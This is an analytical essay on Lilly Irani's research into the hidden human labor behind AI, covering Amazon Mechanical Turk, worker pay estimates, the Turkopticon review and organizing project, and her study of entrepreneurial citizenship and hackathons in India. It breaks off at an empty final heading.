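# Lilly Irani on the hidden labor behind AI and the politics of innovation

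## Hidden labor: Irani's account of the people behind AI

Lilly Irani is a scholar of communication and science studies who writes about the people who do the routine work behind computer systems and the prestige of those who design them. Much of her research concerns Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks that Amazon ran from 2005 until September 2026. She argues that AI depends on large numbers of poorly paid workers and that technology companies gain from keeping them out of sight. Her later work on India examines entrepreneurial citizenship, the ideal of the innovator as a model citizen.

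Irani earned bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science at Stanford, finishing in 2004, and spent four years as a designer at Google. She completed a doctorate in informatics at UC Irvine in 2013 and joined UC San Diego the same year. She is a professor in its Department of Communication, where she gained tenure in 2019. In 2023 she became the first faculty director of the university's Labor Center. With the programmer M. Six Silberman, she built Turkopticon, a tool that MTurk workers used to review the people who hired them.

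One of Irani's jobs at Google illustrates most of her later argument. Google checked advertisements for links to pornography or alcohol sales. Its software could not decide every case, so the company hired people in India to check the rest. Irani had to design the screen that advertisers saw while they waited. She recalls in *Difference Work*, a conversation with Sengul-Jones, that the screen had to tell advertisers Google was checking the link without revealing that humans were doing it. Customers probably imagined a clever algorithm, which she thinks was good for business and the stock price.

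### How MTurk turned people into a service

Amazon first built the system for itself. Its retail site had filled up with duplicate pages for the same products, a problem its engineers had described as "insurmountable" for AI. Hiring a large temporary staff would have been slow and expensive, so the engineers put the pages on a website where people anywhere could look for duplicates and be paid for each product they checked. Amazon opened the marketplace to other employers in November 2005. Silberman and Irani's *Operating an employer reputation system* explains that workers had to agree that they were independent contractors and not employees. The following year, Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, presented the marketplace at MIT alongside the company's new cloud computing services. He called it "human-as-a-service", echoing a term his audience already knew, software-as-a-service,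 which means programs that customers rent over the internet.

Suppose a shop wants to know the color of the product in each of 10,000 photographs. The shop is the requester, MTurk's word for a person or organization that posts tasks and decides whether to pay for the results. It needs little more than a valid credit card. It sets a price per photograph and posts the batch through a web form or its own code. It can restrict the batch to workers in certain countries, workers who have passed certain tests, or workers with a high approval rate, the share of their past submissions that requesters accepted. Workers who don't meet the criteria never see the task.

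All other workers find the task in a list, with a short description, a sample, a price and the name the requester has chosen to display. A worker marks the color in a photograph and submits the answer. The requester receives the answer, the time it took, and a string of letters and numbers instead of the worker's name. To decide which answers to trust, a requester might give the same photograph to several workers and treat the majority's answer as correct, or include photographs whose color it already knows.

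Then the requester accepts or rejects each piece of work, again through code or by uploading a spreadsheet. If the work is accepted, the worker is paid and Amazon takes a percentage. If it is rejected, the worker gets nothing, and the requester doesn't have to explain why. In an earlier essay for the magazine *Limn*, Irani pointed out that the requester received the work and its intellectual property even after rejecting it. To the programmer, the exchange looks like calling a function and getting 10,000 values back.

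Large requesters also automated the management of workers. One of them, Dahn Tamir, told Irani that reading a worker's email cost more than the task had paid, so everything had to run "on autopilot". Another, the founder of a crowdsourcing firm, admitted he could not settle disputes at this scale, but he still used the complaints to judge how well his algorithm was sorting workers.

Amazon's slogan for MTurk was "artificial artificial intelligence". In ordinary AI, a machine does something that seems to need human judgment. On MTurk, a programmer could issue the same kind of command and get the same kind of result, but a person supplied the judgment, so the artificial intelligence was itself an imitation. An article in Global Dialogue, the magazine of the International Sociological Association, gives the commercial reasoning, which was to use people wherever they did a task more efficiently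 than computers. Bezos's example, quoted in Verso Books' *The Mechanical Turk*, was paying a penny to learn whether a photograph had a human in it. The service was named after an earlier supposed machine that relied on a hidden person, the eighteenth-century Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing "automaton" with a chess master inside the cabinet.

The labor was "hidden" in the sense that a requester could not see where a particular worker was sitting, whether she needed the money, or why she had answered as she did. Amazon never kept it secret that people did the work, and the brand name, Mechanical Turk, alluded to it.

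### "The cultural work of microwork"

Irani explains what follows from this most fully in *The cultural work of microwork* (2015). Microwork is data work (producing, labeling, checking or correcting the data that AI systems use) that an employer divides into small tasks and pays for by the task. Her argument has three premises: the interface keeps workers out of view; this lets their employers think of themselves as builders of technology rather than managers of labor; and that self-image has cultural and financial value.

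The first premise is close to a plain description of the system, though people can disagree about why Amazon designed it that way. Sharon Chiarella, the Amazon vice president in charge of MTurk, told Irani that showing so little about workers reduced the number of decisions employers had to make and prevented discrimination by race or gender. Another innocent explanation is that programmers learn to hide the inner workings of one component from the next, a habit Irani herself describes, because large systems can't be built otherwise. Neither explanation refutes her argument, which is about the effects of the design and doesn't depend on a conspiracy. But both distinguish MTurk from the Google screen, where concealment was one of the requirements.

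Her best evidence for the second premise is a story that a technology blogger, Stig Hammond, told when MTurk launched. An automatic email system at his company had broken and was not worth fixing, so Hammond assigned Wamique, a promising member of the support staff, to sort the messages by hand. Hammond felt bad about it. The office began calling Wamique the "Human API", after the standard commands that programs use to call on each other. Irani reads the story as a small crisis among people who liked to think their workplace had no hierarchy, because everyone could see who had to do the machine's job. MTurk moves such work out of the office, which also removes the discomfort. She saw the result at an industry hackathon in San Francisco, where programmers spent a day building applications on top of crowd labor. One application paid people in India to pick up trash from the street. The programmers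 had food, wi-fi and each other's company, while the workers appeared only as inputs to the code.

This argument rests on four years of involvement with the industry, three conferences, several formal interviews with executives, and a close reading of the interface and what people wrote about it. These sources are good evidence of how crowdsourcing entrepreneurs talked about themselves, but weaker evidence about requesters in general. By Irani's own account, requesters included nonprofits, major corporations and spammers, and the spammers presumably had no ideal of the creative workplace to protect.

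Irani supports her financial premise with an exchange from an industry panel. The head of a crowdsourcing startup wondered aloud whether he ran a labor business or a software-as-a-service business. A venture capitalist answered that software "has a higher multiplier in the market", and that he had hoped he was investing in a technology company. Investors estimate a company's value by multiplying its revenue or profit by a number called the multiplier. If a firm earns $10 million a year, it is worth $20 million with a multiplier of two and $80 million with a multiplier of eight, even though its staff and customers are the same. Investors pay the higher figure because they expect a technology company's profits to grow faster than its costs.

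Irani has a second anecdote, about a chief executive beside her on a panel who wrote "NO CONTROVERSY" in his notebook. Both anecdotes come from people with money at stake and are believable, but nobody here has compared the valuations of similar firms that did and did not advertise their workers. By Irani's account, these companies told investors about their automated management and their steady supply of replaceable workers. This suggests that the companies were not exactly concealing the labor, and that their valuations rose because investors were assured it would stay cheap and cause no trouble.

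### Rearranged work and mutual dependence

Two shorter essays from the same year extend the argument. *Justice for "Data Janitors"* (2015), written for the magazine *Public Books*, opens with Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology looks like magic. Irani responds that people are working behind what looks like magic, and that automation rearranges labor more than it removes it. When a company automates a task, somebody else usually has to prepare the inputs, handle the exceptions and correct the errors, often for less money and recognition.

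Irani (2021) returned to the theme in *What is digital labor and how does it change us?*, a review of *Heteromation*, Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi's book about the unpaid and underpaid human effort in computer systems. In one example, Brazilian banks installed "self-service" kiosks in shops, and the shopkeepers ended up translating customers' wishes into commands, making repairs and giving advice, with no share of the value the banks gained. In another, a robotic seal sold as a companion for the elderly held residents' attention only when care staff coaxed them to play with it. Irani agrees with the book that accounts of automation leave out this kind of coordination, and adds that gender and race shape which work people come to regard as mechanical.

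The claim is too strong as a general law, though, and her own history of computing contains a counterexample. In the early twentieth century a "computer" was a person, usually a woman, who did calculations for scientists and engineers. Some of these women later became programmers, translating scientists' formulas into instructions for room-sized machines. Compilers, programs that did much of this translating automatically, then displaced them. New work appeared elsewhere in the industry, but that particular job disappeared rather than moving to a cheaper country or behind a screen. Whether a given piece of automation rearranges work or eliminates it has to be determined case by case.

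*Difference and Dependence among Digital Workers* (2015) is about the relation between the two groups. On MTurk, Irani writes, some people are employers, entrepreneurs and programmers, while "others simulate computation for them". The programmer's standing as an innovator depends on the workers and also on keeping them at a distance, which makes it fragile. Workers depend on the programmers for income, and many cannot easily go elsewhere because they are caring for someone at home. In the conversation with Sengul-Jones, Irani describes workers who, without pay, trained newcomers and advised requesters on how to design tasks because they feared that disappointed requesters would leave.

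Requesters and workers depend on each other, but not equally. A requester could drop a worker without losing anything, while a worker who lost a good requester lost wages. In a note on her website, *Difference, dependence, and the multitudes in South Atlantic Quarterly*, Irani says the essay is partly about the limits of solidarity between such groups.

### Not automated, or not fairly shared?

Readers have drawn two conclusions from work like this. One is that AI is not really automated. The other, more modest, is that the automation is real but the people who helped to make it get too little of the money and the credit. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist of digital labor, is close to the first view. His *Review of My Book "Waiting for Robots" in the MIT Technology Review* (2025) quotes the line that "humans steal the jobs of robots". Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020), who cite Irani, are somewhere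 between the two views. They infer from the existence of microwork that the AI industry is labor-intensive.

The conclusion depends on when people do the work. Sometimes a person does the job when a customer asks for it, as did the workers who checked Google's advertisements and the MTurk workers who helped the robotics company Willow Garage's "autonomous" robots clean house. In these cases the strong conclusion, that the service was not automated at the time, is correct. In other cases a person labels examples beforehand and a machine-learning system then runs without her, just as a dictionary can be used without the lexicographers who wrote it. Labeling this training data supports a claim about pay and credit, but it doesn't show that the finished system is fake.

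Irani's article contains both kinds of case and does not always distinguish between them. One section is titled "The dream of artificial intelligence, on life support", and she calls MTurk a stopgap for AI that had not arrived. She also acknowledges that machine learning could work for some tasks, given data people had classified.

The most serious problem for the strong conclusion is that AI can now do much of the simple work that once needed hidden people. In the *Limn* essay, Irani described picking out a puppy among cats as an open research problem for computers. Current models can do that and much more. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5%. About thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2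 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Freelance projects are not microwork, and the best agent still fails at most of them, but they are mostly far harder than naming the color of a shirt. If a model can complete two in five of these projects, it is hard to believe that a person must be secretly answering the simple questions. Models can now also label data for other models.

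There is evidence, though, that many people still do data work. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the Communications Workers of America's Alphabet local and the advocacy group TechEquity, combines a survey of 160 data workers in the United States with 15 in-depth interviews. The workers were employed through chains of contractors that serve large technology companies. Their median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. A quarter relied on public assistance. One interviewee, Kirn Gill II, who rates search results for Google, said people like him were treated as "little more than employee ID numbers".

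*Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (2026), an excerpt from Julián Posada's book *Platform Extractivism*, examines the data-work industry in Venezuela. Posada, who teaches at Yale, interviewed 38 data workers and analyzed web traffic and the instructions that platforms gave to annotators. He did not initially plan to study Venezuela. In *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (2026), an interview with Justin Hendrix, he recalls that a colleague noticed an unexplained amount of traffic to data-work sites from the country, whose economy was collapsing.

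In one family in the book, the 13-year-old son was the first to open an account on a platform called Hive, where he labeled images of cars, signs and roads on an old school computer. He earned 18 cents. His father, a computer science teacher, made just over $2 on his first day. By December 2020 the whole family was doing this work, and on their best day they made $20 in total labeling objects in footage of apartments. Within months the better tasks had gone and the pay had dropped, until the family no longer earned the $5 a week on Hive that they needed to withdraw any money.

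These two sources answer the objection only in part. Posada did his fieldwork remotely, starting in 2020, and interviewed this family in the summer of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a four-country study which found that nearly all data work was fragmented and paid by the piece, draws on research projects that ran between 2017 and 2023. Neither is strong evidence of what the models of late 2026 still need from people. The American report is more recent, but a union that organizes these workers helped to produce it, and a survey of 160 people at one moment cannot show whether the total amount of data work is growing or shrinking. Of its respondents, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. They may be wrong, but if they are right, data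 work is essential to AI now and is also helping to bring about its own decline.

The American findings also alter Irani's account of how the hiding works, because they show that workers can be invisible without an interface between them and programmers like the one she described on MTurk. Many of these workers are employed by contractors for an hourly wage, and subcontracting and non-disclosure agreements keep them out of view.

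Irani still maintains that AI depends on human workers. *Turkopticon* (Irani, 2025) opens with an MTurk worker on a farm in West Virginia, who tells readers that anyone doing machine learning probably hires "workers like me". That is hard to dispute if it includes people who hired such workers in the past, and it is enough to support the modest conclusion.

The modest conclusion still needs its own argument, because low pay is not necessarily unfair. Defenders of crowdsourcing told Irani that nobody forced anyone to take the tasks, and an economist might add that wages stay low wherever millions of people can do a job. She replied that requesters were guessing, because they could not see the workers' circumstances, and that a significant minority relied on MTurk as their main income. People will weigh that differently depending on what they think a fair wage is. Her case is much stronger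 on the terms of the exchange. A requester could refuse to pay, give no reason and keep the work, and Amazon's site gave workers no way to screen out requesters who did this habitually. One can think those terms were bad for workers even if one believes that AI is, or soon will be, fully automated.

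## Turkopticon: from reviewing employers to organizing workers

Irani and Silberman built Turkopticon because MTurk's rules left workers exposed to bad requesters. Researchers disagree about how badly workers fared. Some estimate typical pay at less than $2 an hour, but a large survey found that most workers did not consider requesters abusive.

### What MTurk paid

Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017) give an often-cited low estimate of workers' pay in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*. They analyzed the logs of a browser add-on that showed workers what tasks paid per hour. The logs cover 2,676 workers and 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017. The median worker earned $1.77 an hour, and only 4% earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage.

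Unpaid time accounts for part of this. Workers gave up on about 13% of the tasks they accepted, and these tasks took up 32% of the recorded hours. Leaving those hours out would raise average pay across the whole dataset by almost half. The logs do not record why workers gave up, but the instructions may have been confusing or the page broken. The median abandoned task lasted 28 seconds and the mean was over six minutes, so a few very long ones must account for most of the lost time. For some of these, the worker had probably walked away from the computer with the task still open.

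The median worker in the logs had also barely used MTurk, spending about six hours on tasks and making $11.90 in total. A median across workers gives someone who tried the site for an afternoon the same weight as a heavy user, and beginners chose tasks badly. Sherry Stanley, who later led Turkopticon, recalls in Irani's 2025 chapter that she wasted two or three days on transcription tasks because the prices looked high. In the logs, transcribing data paid a median of $1.24 an hour.

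Surveys gave higher figures. For the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, Berg surveyed 814 workers on MTurk and 353 on a rival platform, CrowdFlower, in November and December 2015 (*Income security in the on-demand economy*, 2016). This survey put pay at around $5 an hour, according to a review by Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues (*Is it ethical to use Mechanical Turk for behavioral research?*, 2023). A slide presentation, *An inefficient (and unfair) technological revolution* (Berg, 2017), gives average earnings of $138 a week, or about $4.45 an hour, for crowdworkers who averaged 31 hours a week and so were evidently not casual users.

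Moss and colleagues asked whether MTurk deserved its reputation for exploitation. They argued that earlier surveys had let workers select themselves, which overrepresented the most active. They therefore listed 43,274 people who had completed at least one task in October or November 2019, divided them by experience and sampled at random within each group. Their two surveys of American workers drew 4,094 responses. Respondents' finances resembled those of Americans in general, and most did not find the work stressful or the requesters abusive. Respondents also said it was possible to earn more than $10 an hour.

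That last number is what respondents thought a person could earn, and Moss and colleagues acknowledge that the question may push the estimate up. They also cite an earlier analysis of recorded activity that put wages at $5.70 or more. All of them worked for CloudResearch, a company that runs studies on MTurk and had an interest in the site's reputation. Their random sampling is still an improvement on asking for volunteers. A bigger worry is that they drew the sample from CloudResearch's own database, which will miss people who did only commercial data work if it mainly covers academic studies. In the logs that Hara and colleagues analyzed, surveys paid a median of $4.88 an hour, about four times as much as transcribing data, so the two teams may have been describing different jobs.

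In later ILO surveys of five platforms including MTurk, Gizmodo reported, pay averaged $4.43 an hour for paid work alone and $3.31 when unpaid activities such as searching for tasks were included. My best reading of all these numbers is that regular workers made around $5 an hour in the mid-2010s and newcomers much less, and that most people in both groups earned less than the American minimum wage.

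The logs partly support Moss and colleagues on mistreatment. The add-on recorded an outcome for less than a third of tasks, and requesters rejected only 0.6% of those. But a few workers could still be seriously harmed, because a single requester could reject everything a worker had done that day. Workers needed to know which requesters did this.

### How the reviews worked

In 2008 Irani and Silberman posted a task on MTurk that asked workers to draft their own bill of rights. The founders recall in *Stories We Tell About Labor* (Irani and Silberman, 2016) that the answers sometimes conflicted, but eight complaints kept coming up. Workers did not know whether they would be paid. Requesters rejected work arbitrarily, posted fraudulent tasks, set impossible time limits and paid late. Neither requesters nor Amazon's administrators answered messages, workers bore the cost of requesters' mistakes,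 and the pay was low.

Turkopticon was a website and a browser add-on. In MTurk's list of tasks, the add-on displayed a box beside the requester's name with scores from one to five for communicativity, generosity, fairness and promptness. It also linked to written reviews. Workers could use this information to decide whether to take a task, and could add a review afterwards.

Irani dates the project's start to 2009, while Krista Pawloski, an MTurk worker who became one of its lead organizers, calls it a class project from 2008 in *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, published in In These Times. The difference may depend on whether one counts from the survey or the launch. Accounts of its usage also differ. Irani's chapter describes a peak of 20,000 workers a month writing reviews, whereas Irani and Silberman had earlier reported 20,000 monthly visitors. The earlier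 description is more plausible, since many visitors would have come only to read.

There was no guarantee that the reviews would be any good, since anyone could post one and nobody checked them. Good tasks were also limited, so a worker who praised a generous requester invited competition. A purely selfish worker would have kept the best requesters secret, or even given them bad reviews.

### What a reputation was worth

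In *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?*, Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2020) tested Turkopticon's reviews in two experiments and studied what happened when the site broke down.

In the first experiment, the researchers created 36 requesters on MTurk. They gave twelve of them good reviews on Turkopticon and twelve bad ones, adapted from real reviews, and left the other twelve without reviews. The requesters took turns, an hour at a time over three days, offering 20 cents for picking out the alcoholic drinks on a grocery receipt. On the third afternoon, a worker noticed that the requesters resembled one another and posted a list of them on Reddit, suggesting that the reviews were fake. The researchers explained themselves and promised to pay everybody.

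In their preferred analysis, which leaves out the last twelve hours, requesters with good reviews received work 84% faster than those with bad reviews, and those without reviews received it 36% faster. The quality of the work hardly differed. Using earlier estimates of how workers responded to pay, the researchers calculated that a requester with bad reviews would have to offer 59 cents to recruit as quickly as a well-reviewed one offering 20 cents. When they asked 100 workers how they chose unfamiliar requesters, 55 mentioned Turkopticon.

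The second experiment tested whether the reviews were accurate. One research assistant chose tasks according to the requester's reputation and passed them to another, who completed them without seeing the reviews and so could not work harder for the better requesters. Across about 600 tasks, well-reviewed requesters paid an effective $2.83 an hour, and the others just under $2.00. Requesters with bad reviews rejected about 7% of the work, compared with just over 1% for those with good reviews. About 80% of the gap in pay arose because the worse requesters' tasks took longer, and the rest came from rejections.

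So the reviews contained real information, and a worker who followed them could earn about 40% more. That doesn't mean Turkopticon raised pay across MTurk by 40%, because if every worker had followed the same reviews, they would all have competed for the same tasks. Overall pay would rise only if bad requesters had to improve or leave.

Turkopticon's servers failed seven times during the period the researchers studied, for about ten hours on average, which let them examine the site's effect. During the failures, workers moved from good requesters who were not well known to good ones who were. Small, honest requesters had evidently been relying on the site. Requesters with bad reputations were largely unaffected. Benson and colleagues infer that these requesters had already been recruiting workers who didn't use Turkopticon, so the tool protected its users but did not stop the worst requesters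 from finding other workers.

### Too much credit for designers

Irani's own criticism of Turkopticon began with its press coverage. Fifteen news articles appeared between 2009 and 2015, one headlined "Union 2.0". Workers on the forums pointed out that the articles kept telling the same story, in which technologists had created a digital sweatshop and better technologists would now fix it. Irani and Silberman call this the "design savior complex". The story left out the forums, where workers had been training newcomers and sharing good tasks all along, and Miku, a worker who ran a copy of Turkopticon for when the main site was too slow. The founders found out about the copy only in 2013.

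Sympathetic coverage could also backfire. Kristy Milland, who ran the forum Turker Nation, observed that articles about people earning $1 or $2 an hour attracted new requesters who expected to pay that much. The figure had come from the founders' own informal surveys. Milland was relying on what she saw on the site, not a count of requesters, but her explanation is plausible.

The founders began telling journalists that they would help with a story only if the journalist also spoke to workers. When a startup offered to buy Turkopticon, the founders refused on the grounds that workers had written the reviews and the founders had no right to sell the value those workers had created.

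Irani's criticism in her 2025 chapter is harsher. After ten years, she writes, the volunteers who maintained the site were burning out, and Amazon had not dealt with the causes of workers' complaints, leaving Turkopticon and the forums to repair the damage. Silberman (2015), *Human-Centered Computing and the Future of Work*, provides some independent support. It reproduces an email in which Amazon's support staff tell a worker that their department is too small for a system to track complaints and suggest signing up for Turkopticon. In *Interrupting invisibilities, bridging worlds*, an essay published under the joint name Irani-Silberman, the founders report that when executives were asked why they did not fix MTurk, they replied that "the community" handled the problems.

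This shows that Amazon found Turkopticon convenient. It's less clear that Amazon would have fixed anything without it, because workers made the same complaints in 2008, before the tool existed, and Amazon didn't act on them then either.

### From reviews to campaigns

Unlike reviewing requesters, campaigning for changes to MTurk required workers to agree with one another, which was difficult on the forums. In research published in 2015, Irani, Niloufar Salehi and others, including two MTurk workers, found that some workers were afraid to discuss organizing there because arguments over what workers could reasonably expect had turned into what they called "mega-drama". The group built a separate site, Dynamo, as a safer place to plan. In one of Dynamo's first campaigns, Milland organized letters from workers to Jeff Bezos, which led to coverage of workers as organizers in *The Atlantic* and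 the *Financial Times*.

Turkopticon began changing hands in 2019. Irani's chapter is the main source for this period, and she writes as a participant who raised the money and worked with the organizing committee. She deliberately left out details that might put organizers at a disadvantage, and an organizer reviewed the text. The chapter does not include Amazon's version of events.

Irani had obtained a grant to rebuild the software and hire an organizer. She invited everyone who had ever contributed to Turkopticon to a series of workshops, and forty workers took part. They decided to spend the money on training workers to organize, since workers already knew how the forums operated. From then on, only workers could vote on key decisions. Handing over the software was harder. Irani arranged for two workers to learn programming, but the system depended on too many layers of code, so sympathetic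 software engineers maintained it under the workers' direction.

The committee surveyed workers in 2020 to find a cause that would unite them. It avoided the minimum wage, which was likely to cause conflict. The overwhelming majority of respondents agreed on opposing mass rejections, in which a requester refuses to pay for a large batch of finished tasks. Stanley had once done about 80 simple tasks for a requester, gone on to other work and returned to find more than 80 rejections on her account. Neither the requester nor Amazon answered her.

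Rejections often hurt workers more by lowering their approval rates than by denying them pay. Nearly four in ten of the tasks in Hara and colleagues' logs required a minimum approval rate. Suppose a requester rejects 80 tasks in one day from each of two workers with otherwise perfect records. A worker with 1,000 approved tasks would see her rate fall to 92.6%, while one with 200,000 would see his fall only to 99.96%. If requesters ask for 95%, he still qualifies, but she needs 520 approvals in a row to qualify again. She has to earn those from requesters with lower standards, who often pay less.

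In a 2021 petition, Turkopticon asked Amazon to limit how many rejections could count against a worker when a requester rejected everything, suggesting ten a day. Under that rule, the first worker's approval rate would have fallen only to 99.0% (1,000 out of 1,010), though she would still have lost the pay for all 80 tasks. Turkopticon also asked Amazon to consult the workers' forums.

These were modest demands. Requesters would have kept the right to reject work, which the petition defended because "there are bad workers". As written, the cap applied only when a requester rejected all the work. A requester who had sorted the good answers from the bad could still have penalized the bad ones in full, including junk submitted in bulk.

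In 2022 a company called AI Insights rejected every one of 70,000 tasks that paid a penny each. The unpaid wages came to about $700, but each rejection went on a worker's record. According to Turkopticon, Amazon admitted six months later that an error in AI Insights' code had caused the rejections, and one Amazon representative asked the organizers whether they knew what name the company was now using. Amazon still refused to compensate the workers. Organizers also brought a worker to a meeting with Amazon. Her approval rate had fallen so far that she could no longer work on the site. Pawloski recalls that Amazon's staff agreed the rejections were unfair but said they could not remove them. If Turkopticon's account is right, Amazon was not enforcing its own terms of service, which prohibited rejecting work without good reason.

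### What workers won, and the end of MTurk

The organizers sent Amazon a weekly report on badly rated requesters and met its staff to pass on complaints. Pawloski writes in In These Times that they also helped more than 1,000 workers overturn mistaken suspensions over the past few years. Getting an account back could restore a worker's livelihood. But Amazon decided each case and kept the rules the same. After three years of correspondence and meetings, and a few thousand signatures, it had granted neither of the petition's demands.

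By then much of the work was moving away from MTurk. In 2024 Turkopticon decided to support data workers on all platforms, while continuing to press for changes at MTurk. Its organizers joined a research project in which data workers from Kenya, Syria, Venezuela and other countries documented their own working conditions.

News that Amazon would close MTurk broke on August 25, 2026. Kauffman (2026) writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that only a fraction of users saw the yellow banner announcing the closure, and that most of the workers she encountered heard about it from one another. Two days later, Amazon emailed workers to thank them for their contributions and ask them to update their payment details. The site closed on September 30.

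Krystal Kauffman started on MTurk in 2015, when an illness forced her to work from home, and became a Turkopticon organizer in 2020. She objects that Amazon gave just over a month's notice to people who depended on the income, some of whom had few other ways to earn a living. Pawloski, who began tagging photographs on MTurk during maternity leave in 2008, calls the closure "bittersweet, but not unexpected". She thinks Amazon had been pulling back for years and letting competitors take the business. Neither mentions Amazon consulting Turkopticon about the closure, though the group had met with Amazon's staff for years.

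## Entrepreneurial citizenship: the argument of "Chasing Innovation"

While MTurk workers were posting reviews on Turkopticon, Irani was also doing fieldwork in Delhi among designers and engineers who hoped to improve the lives of India's poor. Like the programmers who built on MTurk, they thought of themselves as creators, but they also wanted to serve their country. In *Chasing Innovation*, Irani (2019) calls their ideal entrepreneurial citizenship, in which a person can open up new markets, create economic value and help build the nation "all at the same time". The book won the International Communication Association's Outstanding Book Award and the Diana Forsythe Prize in anthropology.

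Entrepreneurial citizenship is the idea that good citizens should treat social problems as opportunities to design something, find a funder and create economic value for the nation. A good citizen who notices that a village's water is dirty, for example, would design a remedy and find someone to fund it. This differs from selling water filters for a living, which is a business, from founding a company to supply the village cheaply, which is a social enterprise, and from voting and complaining to the council, which is an ordinary civic duty. People can live up to the ideal without owning a company, for instance by volunteering their skills for a weekend. Irani also uses the term for the laws and institutions that encourage people to act this way.

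Irani thinks the ideal's vagueness helps it spread. In 2012 the Indian government's Planning Commission put a woman selling colored powders on the cover of a report about entrepreneurs, but the report's recommendations were mostly for high-tech companies.

### From planners to entrepreneurs

After independence in 1947, the Indian state took charge of development. The Planning Commission's economists and statisticians drew up Five Year Plans. The government expected citizens to produce, and held up farmers and factory workers as models. Entrepreneurs were a stopgap, people who employed themselves where farms and organized industry had no work for them.

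This changed after 1991, when the government liberalized the economy and gave private companies a larger role in development. Politicians and business leaders first celebrated the "global Indian", a highly educated executive who might well live in Silicon Valley. A 2003 law gave Indians in the United States and other wealthy countries new rights to invest in India. The law initially excluded less skilled Indian workers in the Middle East, although they sent more money home.

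In 2004 voters unexpectedly threw out the governing party, and business associations adopted the new goal of "inclusive growth", in which companies would make money while helping the poor. At Davos in 2011, the head of one of India's largest banks called development "a responsibility for everybody and an opportunity for everybody". According to *Hackathon* (Irani, 2024), a 2013 law required large companies to give 2% of their profits to social causes, which could include technology incubators. Two years later Narendra Modi's government replaced the Planning Commission with NITI Aayog, a think tank that was supposed to support entrepreneurs.

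This history covers one strand of policy. The state also kept providing food, education and guaranteed rural employment, so it had not left the poor entirely to entrepreneurs.

### Inside a Delhi studio

Irani spent 14 months at a design studio she calls DevDesign, mostly between 2009 and 2012, and returned every year until 2017. She met its founders through a colleague at Google. The studio's engineers, filmmakers, designers and business graduates worked for companies, charities and foundations on products such as water filters and toilets for the poor. Many had left corporate jobs. Besides observing the studio, Irani organized events, analyzed research and taught. She also followed the staff to conferences, interviewed their friends and families, and read government plans and World Bank reports.

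The staff did more than imitate Silicon Valley. In *Lilly Irani on her book, Chasing Innovation*, a 2019 conversation with Christopher Kelty, Irani recalls that the studio's director thought it would be arrogant to claim they could solve a social problem. People talked instead about "doing their bit", an expression with a long history in Indian nationalism. The Silicon Valley people she had worked with were more likely to think they were the smartest in the room.

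A friend of the studio told Irani, "You're just like us." Her closeness to the designers let her hear their doubts and late-night complaints, but it distanced her from the studio's cooks, cleaners and couriers. They joked with her but said little about their work, because they associated her with their employers. She therefore learned much more about the innovators than about the people who worked for them.

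### Five days to build a demo

Irani's most detailed example is a hackathon, which she describes in *Hackathons and the Making of Entrepreneurial Citizenship* (2015). At a hackathon, programmers and designers work intensively for a few days on a piece of software. Vipin, a senior partner at the studio, organized this one in 2012 as part of a festival, on the theme of "open governance". He had thirty applicants and chose seven participants, including Irani. Nearly all worked in design or software, and all spoke fluent English, which only about 4% of Indian adults did in 2005. They had five days to build a demo, a prototype that would show visitors what the finished software might do.

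Nobody expected to get rich from it. Dev, a web developer, had heard a lot of complaints about the government and wanted to see if he could make a difference. Prem, an anthropologist who studied land rights, said people in his field criticized things and "never get around to doing anything".

Vipin thought of the law as a kind of computer code with loopholes, and proposed a website where citizens could point out the weaknesses in draft bills. Prem disagreed. He had followed a land rights law from the ministries in Delhi to the villages, where mining companies, police, activists and landless peasants fought over it, and people with local power could do more or less what they liked, however well the law was worded. But poor Indians had some influence over their politicians, who needed their votes, and Prem wanted software that would strengthen that influence.

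While Vipin was out for a few hours, the others turned this into a plan called Jan Sabha. A website would alert activists and charities to new bills. They would hold meetings in person and upload photographs and scanned papers recording what people wanted. The site would then present these to the people's elected representative.

But only about 10% of Indians used the internet. To reach everyone else, the group needed organizations that already worked with the poor, and would have had to learn how they operated and earn their trust. Prem called this "REAL footwork", and the group had no time for it. Krish, a software engineer, suggested the system could eventually reach villages through automated phone calls, kiosks or text messages, but said they could probably build only a website in five days. With existing code and cheap servers, an experienced programmer could have a basic site running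 in half an hour. Tools for building kiosks, and people who knew how to use them, were much harder to find.

Prem walked out after an argument with Vipin. He did not trust Vipin to carry out the plan once the festival was over. He also had a family to care for and grant applications to write, and was shocked that the others enjoyed working unpaid from morning to night. A festival-goer who had trained at India's National Institute of Design was unsympathetic. She said that "ideological" people endangered group projects and that her school tried to screen them out at admissions interviews. Vipin explained that when time was short, he avoided choosing people who might cause conflict.

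The group kept Prem's idea, but on the morning of the launch the engineers had only a page with broken links, some sample text and a database that did very little. Irani and another designer turned their drawings into a slide presentation and collected some business cards. Two years later there was still no working software and no grant. None of the festival's other workshops had led to a lasting project either.

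Irani argues that hackathons favor fast action among similar people over the slow work of building alliances. That is convincing as an account of those five days. Prem persuaded the group to build something that reflected his politics, but the schedule kept out the people his plan depended on. It's less clear that the hackathon took anyone away from political work. Apart from Prem, most participants would presumably have spent the week at their usual jobs.

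She also claims that hackathons sometimes produce technology but always produce "subjects", meaning people who have learned to see themselves as agents of progress through software. "Always" is too strong, since Prem left before the end and Irani herself went on to write a critique.

### How hope becomes value

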